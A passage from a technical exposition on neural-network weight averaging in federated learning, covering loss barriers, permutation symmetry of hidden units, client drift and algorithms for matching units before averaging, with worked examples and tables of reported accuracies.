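With ReLU, the expansion is not exact, because the ReLU of a mean is generally not the mean of the ReLUs. If a unit receives 3 in one client and −1 in the other, the averaged unit outputs ReLU(1) = 1, while the mean of the clients' outputs is 1.5. The averaged unit's output is below that mean whenever the clients' values have opposite signs, and equals it when the signs agree.

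The linear picture still works as an approximation. Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, proved that for two long vectors of independent Gaussian numbers, the ReLU of the sum and the sum of the ReLUs point in nearly the same direction, with a cosine of about 0.93. They also worked out what would happen in a network without biases if ReLU were perfectly additive and all the cross terms vanished, meaning that each network's weights turned the other network's activations into zero. Layer $\ell$ of the average of two networks would then output

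$$\big(\tfrac12\big)^{\ell}\,\big(f_\ell^{(a)}(x) + f_\ell^{(b)}(x)\big)$$

where $f_\ell^{(a)}$ and $f_\ell^{(b)}$ are the outputs of layer $\ell$ in the original networks. A common positive factor does not change which class has the highest score, so the average would predict the same classes as an ensemble that averages scores, and very wide networks come close to this even when nobody has matched their units.

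The factor reduces the network's confidence. Suppose there are two classes and three layers of weights, and the correct class leads by 6 points in both networks. In the averaged network, it leads by only 1.5. The prediction is still correct, but the loss rises from about 0.002 to 0.20. In this idealized case, shrinking raises the loss without causing mistakes, so any wrong predictions beyond those of the ensemble must come from cross terms or from the behaviour of ReLU.

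A bias in a late layer passes through fewer averaged layers than the input does, so it shrinks less and can dominate the signal. This may partly explain why the late layers in the experiments of Jordan and colleagues became nearly constant.

### The loss barrier

To measure the damage, researchers compute the loss for a whole range of weighted averages. For two networks with weights $w$ and $w'$ and a loss function $\mathcal L$, Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, define the loss barrier as

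$$B(w, w') = \max_{0\le\lambda\le1}\Big[\mathcal L\big((1-\lambda)w + \lambda w'\big) - \big((1-\lambda)\mathcal L(w) + \lambda\mathcal L(w')\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the loss of the mixed network, and the second is the corresponding mixture of the two original losses. An older definition of the barrier, which *Git Re-Basin* (2022) uses, subtracts the plain average of the two losses at every $\lambda$. The two definitions agree if both networks have the same loss. But if the losses are 0.2 and 0.4 and the loss rises linearly between them, the older definition gives a barrier of 0.1, while the definition by Entezari and colleagues gives zero.

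An interpolation plot shows the same information as a curve. Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe (2014), in *Qualitatively characterizing neural network optimization problems*, introduced the technique, which evaluates the loss at a series of points on the straight line through two sets of weights. The horizontal axis shows $\lambda$, with one network at 0 and the other at 1. The point $\lambda = 0.5$ is the equal average, and $\lambda = 0.25$ is the FedAvg result when the first client has three times as many examples as the second. For the two orderings of the example, the mixed network computes $(1-2\lambda)^2x$:

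| $\lambda$ | Hidden weights (output weights are the same) | Function | Squared error at $x = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −1) | $x$ | 0 |
| 0.25 | (0.5, −0.5) | $0.25x$ | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | (0, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| 0.75 | (−0.5, 0.5) | $0.25x$ | 0.56 |
| 1 | (−1, 1) | $x$ | 0 |

The curve peaks in the middle, and the barrier is 1. A barrier of zero means that the curve never rises above the straight line between its ends. It may dip below that line, in which case the average is better than the networks that went into it. The barrier cannot be negative, so it does not measure the depth of the dip. In practice the highest point is usually near the midpoint. Entezari and colleagues found that the value at $\lambda = 0.5$ differed from the maximum by less than 0.0001, so they computed only the midpoint value.

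Mixing in a small share of another network's weights does much less damage. Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026), in *BUMP*, trained 100 image classifiers on CIFAR-10, each sixteen times the usual width, and mixed 10% of one network's weights into another's. Test accuracy fell by 0.07 percentage points on average without matching the units, and rose by 0.18 with matching. A client that contributes a tenth of the average may therefore do little harm even if its units are out of order, at least in networks this wide.

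A straight line covers very little of the space of possible weights, and *What can linear interpolation of neural network loss landscapes tell us?* (2021) calls it a "crude yet simple" measure.

The server's average of two clients always lies on the straight line between them, so a loss barrier on that line matters for averaging even though a curved path of low loss may also join the two networks. With three or more clients, the average lies on none of the lines between pairs, so pairwise barriers are only a guide to its quality.

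### Two networks, one seed or two

The best-known demonstration in federated learning is a 2017 experiment by McMahan and colleagues. They trained two networks, each with two hidden layers of 200 ReLU units, on separate random samples of 600 MNIST digits. Each network took 240 SGD steps with a learning rate of 0.1 and batches of 50. This made 20 passes over its sample, roughly the point where the networks began to overfit. McMahan and colleagues then mixed the two networks' weights in 50 proportions, varying the mixing proportion $\lambda$ from −0.2 to 1.2 to extend slightly past each network, and measured the loss on the full MNIST training set.

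"Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data" tests averaging on two pairs of networks. When the two networks had started from different random seeds, averaging produced a bad model, with a higher loss than either network alone. When both had started from the same seed, the equal average had a significantly lower loss than the better of the two. The paper plots the two cases on different vertical scales, so the heights of the curves are not directly comparable.

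In *Coordination-free Decentralised Federated Learning on Complex Networks* (2023), Valerio, Boldrini and colleagues trained networks on 100 devices, each with an IID share of MNIST and separately drawn starting weights. After local training, the devices had almost the same accuracy, but the first averaging step destroyed most of it. Accuracy recovered over the following rounds and almost reached that of ordinary FedAvg, because the averaging had brought the devices' weights close together, which gave them something like a shared start.

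### Different order or different features

Valerio and colleagues attribute the drop to permutation symmetry, but neither experiment establishes this, because changing the seed can change which features a network learns as well as their order. Deng and colleagues add that separately trained ReLU networks generally also differ in the scale of their channels.

A barrier can arise even when a network has only one hidden unit, so that there is nothing to reorder. Goodfellow and colleagues studied such a network, $y = w_1w_2x$, which has no activation function, and trained it to output 1 for $x = 1$. Any two weights whose product is 1 solve this task. The pairs (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) both give $y = x$, but their average, (1.25, 1.25), gives about $y = 1.56x$.

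There is also direct evidence that features differ between networks. When Jordan and colleagues paired the units of two trained networks to maximize the total correlation, the typical pair had a correlation of only about 0.4. Units that had learned the same feature would have a correlation of 1. Some of the damage in the two-seed experiment therefore probably came from differences that no reordering could remove.

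To isolate the effect of order, Entezari and colleagues took a single trained network and reordered its hidden units at random. The copies compute the same function, so any barrier between them is due to order alone. Across several widths, depths and datasets, these barriers were very similar to those between networks trained from different seeds, so differences in order are enough to produce barriers that large.

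The following barriers are for different seeds, without matching, and use the share of misclassified training images as the loss.

| Network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer of 1,024 units | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Two convolutional layers | 0.02 | 0.31 |
| VGG-16, a 16-layer convolutional network | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| ResNet-18, an 18-layer residual network | 0.89 | 0.90 |

Guessing among ten classes gives an error of 0.90, so the averages of the deep networks were no better than guesses. For these networks, the similarity between the barriers for reordered copies and those for different seeds is weak evidence, because any two networks that are unrelated position by position might reach the same ceiling. The shallow networks are more informative because their barriers were well below the ceiling and changed with width and depth in almost the same way for both kinds of pair.

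Even so, the comparison does not show how much of the barrier between networks trained from different seeds reordering their units would remove. If two networks are reordered copies of each other, undoing the reordering removes the entire barrier. Entezari and colleagues conjectured that a suitable reordering would also remove the barrier between most pairs of sufficiently wide networks trained separately.

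McMahan and colleagues tested averaging with a shared seed in an easy case, where the two clients had IID samples and took only 240 steps from their common starting point before their models were successfully averaged.

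## Whether clients that start from the same weights fall out of order

Papers on matching usually start from the claim that local training puts hidden units out of order, and that non-IID data make this worse. Li and colleagues explain the reasoning in their 2022 paper on position-aware neurons. A client's loss is the same for every order of its hidden units, so units may change places during training, perhaps more often when the clients' data differ. But they also point out that earlier work on matching had asserted this without evidence or an estimate of how many units move.

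The opposing view is that a shared start keeps the units in the same order. Reordering the units does not change the loss, so the loss does not push two units to swap, and each unit may develop from the same starting point on every client. The same-seed experiment by McMahan and colleagues supports this view for IID data and short training. It is still unclear whether the view also holds when clients have different data and train for many epochs between averages.

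### What the start of a round guarantees

In every FedAvg round after the first, all clients start from the same weights, because the broadcast replaces each client's own weights. This holds even if the clients were initialized with different weights before round one and even if the last average was a poor model.

Within a round, units have to move a certain distance before their weights could suggest a different order. Describe each unit of a layer by its vector of incoming weights, and let $d$ be the smallest distance between any two units at the start of the round. Unit $i$ starts at $v_i$ on both of two clients and ends at $a_i$ on one and $b_i$ on the other. If no unit moves by $d/4$ or more, then for any other unit $j$

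$$\|a_i-b_i\| \le \|a_i-v_i\| + \|v_i-b_i\| < \tfrac{d}{2}$$

$$\|a_i-b_j\| \ge \|v_i-v_j\| - \|a_i-v_i\| - \|v_j-b_j\| > \tfrac{d}{2}$$

Each unit is then closer to the unit at the same position on the other client than to any other unit there, so matching by distance leaves the order unchanged. Random weight vectors of length 1 in many dimensions are nearly orthogonal and about 1.41 apart, so at least one unit would have to move by about a third of its length before another order could fit better. Trained networks may contain units that are much closer together, but averaging units with nearly the same incoming weights in the wrong order does little harm, because only the sum of their outgoing weights matters.

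The server guarantees that clients start each round from the same weights. In decentralized learning, which has no server, each device averages only with its neighbours, so devices begin the next round with different weights. Palmieri, Valerio and colleagues (2026), in *How Network Topology and Data Heterogeneity Shape Decentralized Learning*, analyse such networks assuming that all devices start training with the same weights. After that, the connections between devices determine how quickly averaging reduces the differences between their weights.

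### Matching with and without a shared start

In *C²M³*, Crisostomi, Fumero and colleagues (2024) tested matching in a small federated simulation, also reported in Crisostomi's doctoral thesis, *Model Merging* (2026). Ten clients trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, and the C²M³ algorithm searched for the unit orders that would make the ten networks' weights most similar. When all clients started from the same weights, the algorithm quickly returned identity permutations, which leave every unit in place, so the result was ordinary FedAvg and matching gave no benefit.

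When the clients had different initial weights, matching did help, though not immediately:

| Round | FedAvg, 20 local epochs | With matching | FedAvg, 30 local epochs | With matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.4% | 9.4% | 9.4% | 9.5% |
| 5 | 39.4% | 42.3% | 41.7% | 47.6% |
| 10 | 49.7% | 51.9% | 53.2% | 55.4% |
| 45 | 61.4% | 62.2% | not run | not run |

After round one, the average of the ten separately initialized networks was no better than a guess among ten classes, with or without matching. FedAvg then improved without matching, as expected if the first broadcast gave all clients a common order. The advantage of matching also shrank over time, from 2.9 percentage points in round 5 to 0.8 in round 45 with 20 local epochs. Matching may therefore have helped mainly by giving the clients a better common starting point after round one, rather than by correcting new misalignment in every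 round.

Crisostomi and colleagues call the experiment preliminary, and it leaves some doubt about whether clients with a shared start stay in order. They do not say how they divided the images among the clients, so the test may not cover the non-IID case. The algorithm also starts its search at the identity and improves from there, so it could stop at the identity even if a better order existed further away. It compares only weights, and clients with a shared start keep part of their starting weights at each position, which favors the identity even if some units have come to compute different things. Still, the same algorithm found other orders when the starting weights differed, so it is able to leave the identity.

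### How different the starting weights may be

*Efficient Decentralized Deep Learning by Dynamic Model Averaging* (Kamp, Adilova and colleagues, 2018) examined starting points between identical and entirely separate weights. Ten learners trained on 500 MNIST examples each, and each started from the same random weights plus its own noise. The noise scale $\epsilon$ was relative to the spread of the original weights, and the interval between averages varied.

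If the noise is independent across learners, the starting weights of two learners have correlation $1/(1+\epsilon^2)$. The average of ten sets of starting weights has $\sqrt{1+\epsilon^2/10}$ times the usual standard deviation.

| $\epsilon$ | Correlation between two learners' starting weights | Spread of the average, relative to the usual | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.05 | averaging works |
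| 3 | 0.10 | 1.4 | averaging works |
| 5 | 0.04 | 1.9 | depends strongly on the interval |
| 10 | 0.01 | 3.3 | depends strongly on the interval |
| 20 | 0.002 | 6.4 | averaging fails |

Averaging worked even when the learners' starting weights had a correlation of only 0.1. Mild noise even improved the result when the learners averaged often. Strong noise made the result worse when they averaged only once, at the end, which agrees with the two-seed experiment of McMahan and colleagues.

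The failure at $\epsilon = 20$ probably has little to do with the order of the hidden units. Each learner's weights were about 20 times their usual size, and the averaged weights were about six times the usual size. Weights that large make a network hard to train even without averaging. Kamp and colleagues attribute failed averages to the learners' weights being too far apart relative to the size of the region around a minimum where the loss is convex.

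The separately initialized devices in Valerio and colleagues' study also recovered through repeated averaging. Both results suggest that an initial difference in order matters mostly in the first few rounds. They do not show whether non-IID data create new differences later.

### The same start with different batches

Networks that start from the same weights can also fall out of order. In *Training-time Neuron Alignment through Permutation Subspace for Improving Linear Mode Connectivity*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) trained pairs of networks from the same initial weights on the same data, changing only the order of the batches. For networks with five hidden layers of 200 units, trained on MNIST, averaging the two networks' weights equally gave 59.4% accuracy. Matching the units by their weights before averaging raised this to 96.9%, about as good as the individual networks. With six hidden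 layers, matching raised the accuracy from 63.7% to 96.8%.

Since reordering the units repaired these averages, many units must have been at positions where they did not correspond. This is direct evidence that a shared start does not always keep units in order, even with identical data. However, the damage varied a lot between runs, and the 59.4% has a standard deviation of 24 points. The two networks also trained separately from beginning to end, which resembles one-shot federated learning more than a round of FedAvg.

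The early part of training may matter most. Crisostomi and colleagues cite a finding by Frankle and colleagues that two networks were connected by a straight path of low loss only if they had shared their first few epochs of training. At random starting weights, hardly any unit has a definite function yet, so small differences between batches can determine which unit learns which function. In FedAvg, clients start from random weights only in the first round. Later rounds start from weights that already reflect the clients' combined training, and units with established functions are probably less likely to swap them.

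A pretrained start often keeps networks close enough together to be averaged, but does not guarantee it. Li, Li and colleagues took a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and trained copies of it on CIFAR-10. The copies reached 65.3% on average, but the network made by averaging their weights equally reached only 11.9%. They did not try matching in this case, so the cause could be order or something else. For example, residual networks usually normalize each channel with stored means and variances, which may not suit an averaged network. With a vision transformer pretrained on images and captions, five copies trained on CIFAR-10 with different seeds reached 96.3% on average, and their equal average reached 97.4%. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, the figures were 64.8% and 62.1%.

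### Estimates of how many units move

Li and colleagues (2022) tried to estimate how many hidden units FedAvg misplaces on non-IID data. They trained clients on nearly IID data ($\alpha = 10$) and shuffled some hidden units during local training. Shuffling a client's units along with their weights does not change what its network computes, so any resulting drop in the combined model's accuracy comes from the averaging. They increased the shuffling until accuracy fell to the level they had measured for non-IID clients ($\alpha = 0.1$). On CIFAR-10, this took an average of 0.2 shuffles per client per round, which put about 3.8% of the units out of place.

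The 3.8% is an average over clients whose units were shuffled to very different degrees. At each training step, a client shuffled its units with a small probability, set to give the desired mean number of shuffles per round. With a mean of 0.2 shuffles per round, about 82% of clients complete a round without any. One shuffle moves roughly 18% of the units in a layer, so the experiment mostly combined intact clients with a few badly disordered ones. Non-IID data might misalign a few units on every client, and the same overall share of misaligned units might then do more or less damage.

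The experiment converts a loss of accuracy into the amount of shuffling that would cause an equal loss. It does not measure how many units changed places on the non-IID clients. If client drift caused the entire loss and no unit moved, the calculation would still give 3.8%. The experiment does show that FedAvg is sensitive to order, because a small amount of misalignment is enough to cause a loss of this size.

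Li and colleagues also compared units directly. They ran FedAvg on ten clients with $\alpha = 1$ for 20 rounds and let one client train the resulting global model further. They recorded how strongly each unit responded to 500 test images before and after this local training. They then solved an assignment problem, pairing each unit of the global model with one unit of the client model to minimize the total distance between their responses. The solution is a permutation matrix, where a 1 on the diagonal means that a unit is paired with the same unit in the client model.

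If the shared start had kept every unit in place, the diagonal would have been full, but many entries lay off it. The supplement to the paper mentions a diagonal share of only 0.062. Li and colleagues warn that this share does not give the actual permutation during training. If it did, 94% of the units would have moved, which is hard to reconcile with the estimate of 3.8%.

An assignment can move units that have not changed places. If two ReLU units are inactive on all 500 images, their responses are identical, so the choice between them is arbitrary. Units with similar responses can also swap after a small change in either of them. And if local training makes a unit respond more strongly to everything, its responses may end up closer to those of another unit, even though it still detects the same pattern. These matrices are better used to compare different kinds of network. The diagonal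 was fuller with position-aware neurons, which make a unit's output depend on its position, so these neurons did keep responses more similar position by position.

### Which channels the clients use for a class

*Mechanistic Evidence for Preserved-but-Misaligned Representations in Non-IID FedAvg* (2026) examines which parts of each client's network contribute to which class. Ten clients trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 over 100 rounds, with five local epochs per round. To make the networks easier to analyse, the clients set 99.9% of the weights to zero during local training.

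For each class, the researchers attached a switch to every channel and searched for a small set of channels, which they call a circuit, that was enough to recognize the class on its own. They measured the overlap between two clients' circuits in each layer by dividing the number of channels in both circuits by the number in at least one, then took the mean over layers. This measure matches channels by position, so two clients with the same circuit in different channels would have a low overlap.

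The mean overlap between clients was about 0.80 with IID data and about 0.45 at $\alpha = 0.05$. In control runs without the extreme pruning, the figures were about 0.70 and 0.38. The lower overlap with non-IID data fits the claim that such data put units out of order, but it could have other causes. Under the usual Dirichlet procedure, a client at $\alpha = 0.05$ has almost no examples of about seven of the ten classes. Its circuit for such a class may consist of whatever channels happen to help, and its network may have no unit that represents the class well. In that case, no reordering could make its circuit match another client's.

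The overlap of 0.45 is also much higher than a random order would produce. The global model's circuits contained 24 to 47 of the 448 channels. Two random sets of this size, spread evenly over the layers, would have an overlap of only about 0.03 to 0.06. If the clients' circuits were of similar size, most of the shared structure must have stayed in place. Each client's circuits also overlapped by 0.85 to 0.92 from one round to the next, regardless of how uneven the data were. This would be surprising if units regularly changed places during local training.

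The "misalignment" in the study's title is between the hidden layers and the output layer, not in the order of hidden units. At $\alpha = 0.05$, the global model classified 43.1% of test images correctly. The researchers then froze all its layers except the last and trained a new linear classifier, called a probe, on the outputs of the last hidden layer. The probe reached 64.7%, compared with 68.5% for a probe on the IID model. Retraining only the output layer on 200 images, 20 from each class, raised accuracy from 43.1% to 53.3%. The hidden layers thus still contained much of the information about the classes, but the output layer did not use it well.

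This is a mismatch between layers within one network, while permutation symmetry concerns units at the same position in different networks. The output layer cannot be reordered because each class has a fixed position in it. Averaging many unrelated hidden units would probably damage the features themselves, and a new output layer could not fully restore them. The probe's small loss of 3.8 points suggests that this damage was limited. The loss was larger in the control runs without pruning, from 74.2% to 65.8%. A probe with 4,096 inputs may also do fairly well on poor features, so these figures do not rule out damage to the hidden layers.

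The study also reports that circuits for cats and deer scored 100% in isolation, although the global model recognized no cats or deer. This evidence is weaker than it seems because the test counted only images of the class in question. A circuit that labeled every image "cat" would also score 100% on cats.

### Client drift as the rival explanation

Client drift and misalignment should both get worse when clients train longer between averages and when their data differ more. A drop in accuracy under these conditions is therefore not evidence for one explanation over the other.

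The two-unit network from the earlier sections shows that drift can make the averaged model inaccurate even when the units stay in order. Let both clients start with hidden weights (0.5, −0.5) and output weights (0.5, −0.5), and let the target again be $f(x) = x$. Client A has only positive inputs and client B only negative ones. On A, the second unit is never active, so its weights do not change, and both the hidden and output weights end at (1, −0.5). On B, both end at (0.5, −1). Averaging gives (0.75, −0.75) for both, and the combined network computes about $0.56x$.

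The first unit handles positive inputs on both clients and the second handles negative ones, so the order is already correct. Swapping B's units before averaging would make the result worse. Further rounds improve it, and the network computes $0.77x$ after the second round and $0.88x$ after the third. Each client learns only half the task, and averaging dilutes what the other has learned.

Drift also offers a simple explanation for an output layer that neglects certain classes. Let $p_c$ be the probability that the network gives to class $c$. For an example with the correct class $y$, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weight from hidden unit $l$ to class $c$ is

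$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial U_{lc}} = (p_c - \mathbf{1}[y=c])\,h_l$$

where $\mathbf{1}[y=c]$ is 1 if the example belongs to class $c$ and 0 otherwise. On a client without any cats, the gradient for the cat weights is $p_c h_l$, which is never negative in a ReLU network. Every training step on this client therefore lowers these weights or leaves them unchanged. If one client out of ten has nearly all the cats, the other nine push the cat score down, and the average may hardly ever predict a cat. This would happen even if every hidden unit kept its place, and it would explain why retraining the output layer on a few balanced images helped so much in *Mechanistic Evidence for Preserved-but-Misaligned Representations in Non-IID FedAvg*.

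The two explanations can both be true, since units can only fall out of order if local training moves their weights far enough. But they imply different results from matching. If units have changed places, a good matching method should find an order other than the identity and improve the average, as it did for the deep MNIST networks that trained separately from a shared start. If the clients have only drifted, the method should return the identity and leave accuracy unchanged, as it did in the C²M³ simulation. For standard FedAvg with a shared start, drift is currently the better-supported explanation of most of the accuracy loss on non-IID data. The case for misalignment is stronger when clients train for a long time before their first average, especially from random weights.

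## Matching hidden units before averaging

Before averaging two client networks, the server can reorder the hidden units of one to match those of the other. This requires working out which units correspond.

### The assignment problem

Suppose the server has a measure of how poorly unit $i$ of one network corresponds to unit $j$ of the other. These numbers form a cost matrix $C$. The assignment problem is to pair each unit of one network with exactly one unit of the other at the lowest total cost:

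$$\min_P \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}P_{ij}$$

where $P$ ranges over all permutation matrices. Take three units with these costs:

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 & 9 \\ 2 & 6 & 9 \\ 9 & 9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Choosing the lowest-cost pairs first gives 1–1 and 3–3, with a cost of 1 each. This leaves 2–2, with a cost of 6, for a total of 8. The best assignment leaves out 1–1 and uses 1–2, 2–1 and 3–3, for a total of 2 + 2 + 1 = 5.

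The Hungarian algorithm, which Kuhn published in 1955, always finds the best assignment. Every assignment uses one entry from each row and each column, so subtracting a number from a whole row or column lowers the cost of all assignments equally and does not change which is best. Subtracting 1, 2 and 1 from the three rows and then 1 from the second column gives

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 8 \\ 0 & 3 & 7 \\ 8 & 7 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

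The entries for the assignment 1–2, 2–1, 3–3 are now all zero. Since no entry is negative, no other assignment can have a lower total, and the total in the original matrix is the sum of the subtracted numbers, 5. Larger matrices usually need several rounds of such adjustments. The running time grows with the cube of the number of units, so doubling the width makes it about eight times as long. For 200 units, the cube is 8 million, while there are about $8 \times 10^{374}$ possible orders.

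### Comparing units by weights or by activations

Two units with the same incoming weights and bias detect the same pattern, so the distance between their incoming weight vectors is a natural cost. If $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the vectors in the two networks and $\pi$ is the pairing, then

$$\sum_i \|a_i - b_{\pi(i)}\|^2 = \sum_i \|a_i\|^2 + \sum_i \|b_i\|^2 - 2\sum_i a_i \cdot b_{\pi(i)}$$

The first two sums are the same for every pairing, so minimizing the total squared distance is equivalent to maximizing the total inner product. Papers use both forms.

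The alternative is to run both networks on the same inputs and compare how their units respond. Li and colleagues (2015), whose method Jordan and colleagues adopted, chose the pairing with the highest total correlation between activations. This requires only a small amount of data, which can be unlabeled. Singh and Jaggi (2019), in *Model Fusion via Optimal Transport*, typically used 100 to 400 examples and found that even 25 were enough to do better than plain averaging.

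In federated learning the server normally has no examples, which favours computing the matching cost from the units' weights. The cost can also come from a probability model of the units, as in the Bayesian method of Yurochkin and colleagues.

Matching hidden units by their weights and matching them by their activations gave similar results in the experiments of Singh and Jaggi and in those of *Git Re-Basin*, where matching by weights was orders of magnitude faster. But Sharma and colleagues found that the two methods perform equally well only on trained networks. Matching by weights relies on large weights, which develop late in training, so it may work poorly in the first rounds of federated learning.

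### Several hidden layers

With activations, the server can match each hidden layer separately. Weights are harder to compare because a unit in the second hidden layer lists its incoming weights in the order of the first layer's units. Two such lists are comparable only after the server has matched the first layer. For networks A and B with $N$ layers of weights, the problem is

$$\max_{P_1,\dots,P_{N-1}} \; \sum_{n=1}^{N} \big\langle W_n^{A},\; P_{n-1}^{\top} W_n^{B} P_n \big\rangle, \qquad P_0 = P_N = I$$

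where $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle$ multiplies two matrices entry by entry and adds up the products. With one hidden layer there is only $P_1$, and the Hungarian algorithm finds the best order exactly. With two or more, *Git Re-Basin* contains a proof that the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves it efficiently in general.

Singh and Jaggi match hidden units layer by layer, from input to output. They match the first hidden layer by its incoming weights, reorder the next layer's incoming weights accordingly, match that layer, and so on. The procedure never revisits a layer, so a wrong pairing in one layer distorts the comparisons in all later layers. Wang and colleagues also match in this direction, but their clients retrain the later layers between steps.

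The weight matching algorithm in *Git Re-Basin* makes repeated passes instead. It starts with every unit in place and visits the layers in random order. At layer $n$ it keeps the neighbouring permutations fixed and solves an assignment problem with the similarity matrix

$$S_n = (W_n^{B})^{\top} P_{n-1} W_n^{A} + W_{n+1}^{B} P_{n+1} (W_{n+1}^{A})^{\top}$$

The first term compares incoming weights and the second compares outgoing weights. The algorithm stops when no layer changes, usually after a few seconds or minutes.

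The matching procedure can stop too early. Suppose network A has one input, two hidden layers of two units each, and one output. Its input and output weights are both (2, 1), and each unit in the first hidden layer connects only to the unit at the same position in the second, with weight 2. Network B is the same network with the two units in each hidden layer swapped, so its input and output weights are both (1, 2) and the weights between its hidden layers are the same as A's.

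| Change to B | Squared distance between A's and B's weights |
|---|---|
| None | 4 |
| Swap the units of one hidden layer | 18 |
| Swap the units of both hidden layers | 0 |

An algorithm that changes one layer at a time leaves B as it is, because either swap on its own makes things worse. The input-to-output method solves this case, because the input weights are enough to determine that the first layer needs swapping.

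The random order in which *Git Re-Basin* updates the layers also affects the result. When Crisostomi and colleagues ran it with different seeds on the same pair of networks, the accuracy of the merged network varied by up to 10%. Their algorithm, C²M³, updates all layers together using the Frank–Wolfe method. For each layer, it computes the gradient of the total similarity and uses it to solve an assignment problem. It then moves all the layers part of the way towards these solutions, so the intermediate matrices are blends of several permutations. When merging two networks, C²M³ was about as accurate as *Git Re-Basin*, but it gave the same result every time.

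Liu, Lou and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Neural Network Fusion via Graph Matching*, treat each network as a graph, with the channels as nodes and the weights as edges. Their method, GAMF, scores pairings in neighbouring layers jointly. Suppose that channel $i$ of one network goes with channel $j$ of the other, and in the next layer channel $a$ goes with channel $b$. These two pairings together score

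$$\exp\left(-\frac{(w_{ia} - w'_{jb})^2}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $w_{ia}$ and $w'_{jb}$ are the weights that connect the channels in the two networks and $\sigma$ is a constant. The *Git Re-Basin* objective also depends on pairs of pairings, but it multiplies the two weights instead. The more important difference is in the search.

GAMF begins with soft pairings, in which a channel may belong partly to several others. The Sinkhorn algorithm produces them by dividing the similarities by a temperature $\tau$, taking exponentials, and rescaling rows and columns in turn until each adds up to one. If two channels each have similarity 1 to their counterpart and 0 to the other's counterpart, each belongs 73% to its counterpart at $\tau = 1$ and more than 99.9% at $\tau = 0.1$. GAMF lowers the temperature step by step, so it can revise early pairings as its estimates for the neighbouring layers improve,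 and finishes with the Hungarian algorithm.

### Layers of different widths

A permutation can only match layers of equal width, whereas federated clients may have devices that can run only a narrower network. Singh and Jaggi use optimal transport, a method for moving mass from one set of points to another at the lowest cost. A layer with $n$ units gives each unit a mass of $1/n$, a layer with $m$ units gives each $1/m$, and a matrix $T$ states how much mass goes from unit $i$ to unit $j$:

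$$\min_{T \ge 0} \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}T_{ij}, \qquad \sum_j T_{ij} = \frac1n, \qquad \sum_i T_{ij} = \frac1m$$

Suppose a client has three units and the server's model has two. Each client unit has a mass of 1/3, and each server unit must receive a mass of 1/2. If client unit 1 resembles server unit 1, client unit 3 resembles server unit 2, and client unit 2 lies halfway between them, then server unit 1 receives all of client unit 1 and half of client unit 2. The server therefore averages its first unit with a mixture of two thirds client unit 1 and one third client unit 2.

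With equal widths, an exact solver generally returns a one-to-one pairing instead of a soft matching. Adding a term to the objective that rewards spreading the mass makes the matching soft again. *Transformer Fusion with Optimal Transport* (2023) explains that the Sinkhorn algorithm can then solve the problem much faster than an exact solver. In Singh and Jaggi's experiments, this version lost a little accuracy. The exact solver was already fast enough for them, combining six 11-layer VGG11 networks in about 15 seconds.

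Merging networks of different sizes helped only slightly. Singh and Jaggi merged a VGG11 with 118 million weights into one with 32 million, both trained on CIFAR-10. The merged network had 86.7% accuracy, below the smaller network's 90.7% alone. After further training, the merged network reached 90.9%, while the smaller network stayed at 90.7% with the same further training.

### More than two networks

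With many clients, the simplest approach is to choose one client as a reference and match all the others to it. This makes each network similar to the reference but does not compare the others with one another. Suppose three clients have two hidden units each:

- Client R detects loops and dots.
- Client B detects strokes and loops.
- Client C detects strokes and dots.

With R as the reference, B's loop detector goes to R's loop position, which leaves the dot position for B's stroke detector. C's dot detector goes to the dot position, which leaves the loop position for C's stroke detector. The server therefore averages the two stroke detectors with other detectors rather than with each other. If the server chooses B as the reference instead, the stroke detectors share a position, but the dot detectors of R and C end up in different positions.

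The three pairwise matchings are also inconsistent with one another. R's loop detector matches B's loop detector. B's stroke detector matches C's, which leaves B's loop detector to pair with C's dot detector, and C's dot detector matches R's. Following the matchings from R to B to C and back to R therefore leads from R's loop detector to its dot detector.

C²M³ rules out such contradictions by giving each network $p$ a single permutation $P^p$ that relates it to a common order, which Crisostomi and colleagues call the universe. The matching from network $q$ to network $p$ is then $P^p(P^q)^\top$. Around a circle of three networks, the inner permutations cancel:

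$$P^{A}(P^{C})^\top\, P^{C}(P^{B})^\top\, P^{B}(P^{A})^\top = I$$

The algorithm searches for the permutations that make all pairs of networks as similar as possible, then averages the reordered networks. In the example, no arrangement aligns all three pairs of detectors, so the algorithm would still have to separate one pair, but the choice of which pair would depend on all three networks.

Crisostomi and colleagues merged five residual networks, each four times the usual width, by matching the others to one of the five. Accuracy depended heavily on which one they chose and fell as low as 65%. C²M³ did about as well as matching to the best of the five. They also compared C²M³ with an extension of *Git Re-Basin* that repeatedly matches one network to the mean of the others. For five residual networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different seeds, plain averaging gave 10% accuracy, this extension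 37% and C²M³ 40%. But in their federated simulation, where clients started from the same weights, C²M³ left every unit in place.

### Accuracy after matching

Singh and Jaggi trained networks on CIFAR-10 from different seeds and averaged them with and without matching:

| Networks | Accuracy of each | Ensemble | Plain average | Matched average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two VGG11 | 90.3%, 90.5% | 91.3% | 17.0% | 86.0% |
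| Six VGG11 | 90.3% to 90.5% | 91.9% | 10.0% | 72.2% |
| Two ResNet18 | 93.1%, 93.2% | 93.9% | 18.5% | 77.0% |

Matching recovered most of the lost accuracy, but every matched average was worse than the networks it combined. The benefit of matching was clearer after further training, when the matched average of six networks reached 91.1% accuracy. The plain average reached only 11.0%, even though Singh and Jaggi tried many learning rates. This matters for federated learning because clients start the next round of training from the average.

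Networks trained on different data are harder to match. Liu and colleagues averaged two VGG11 networks trained on non-IID parts of CIFAR-10, which had accuracies of 69.3% and 71.9%. Plain averaging and optimal transport both gave about 10%, and GAMF gave 36.7%. With IID data, optimal transport reached 86.0% and GAMF 87.0%.

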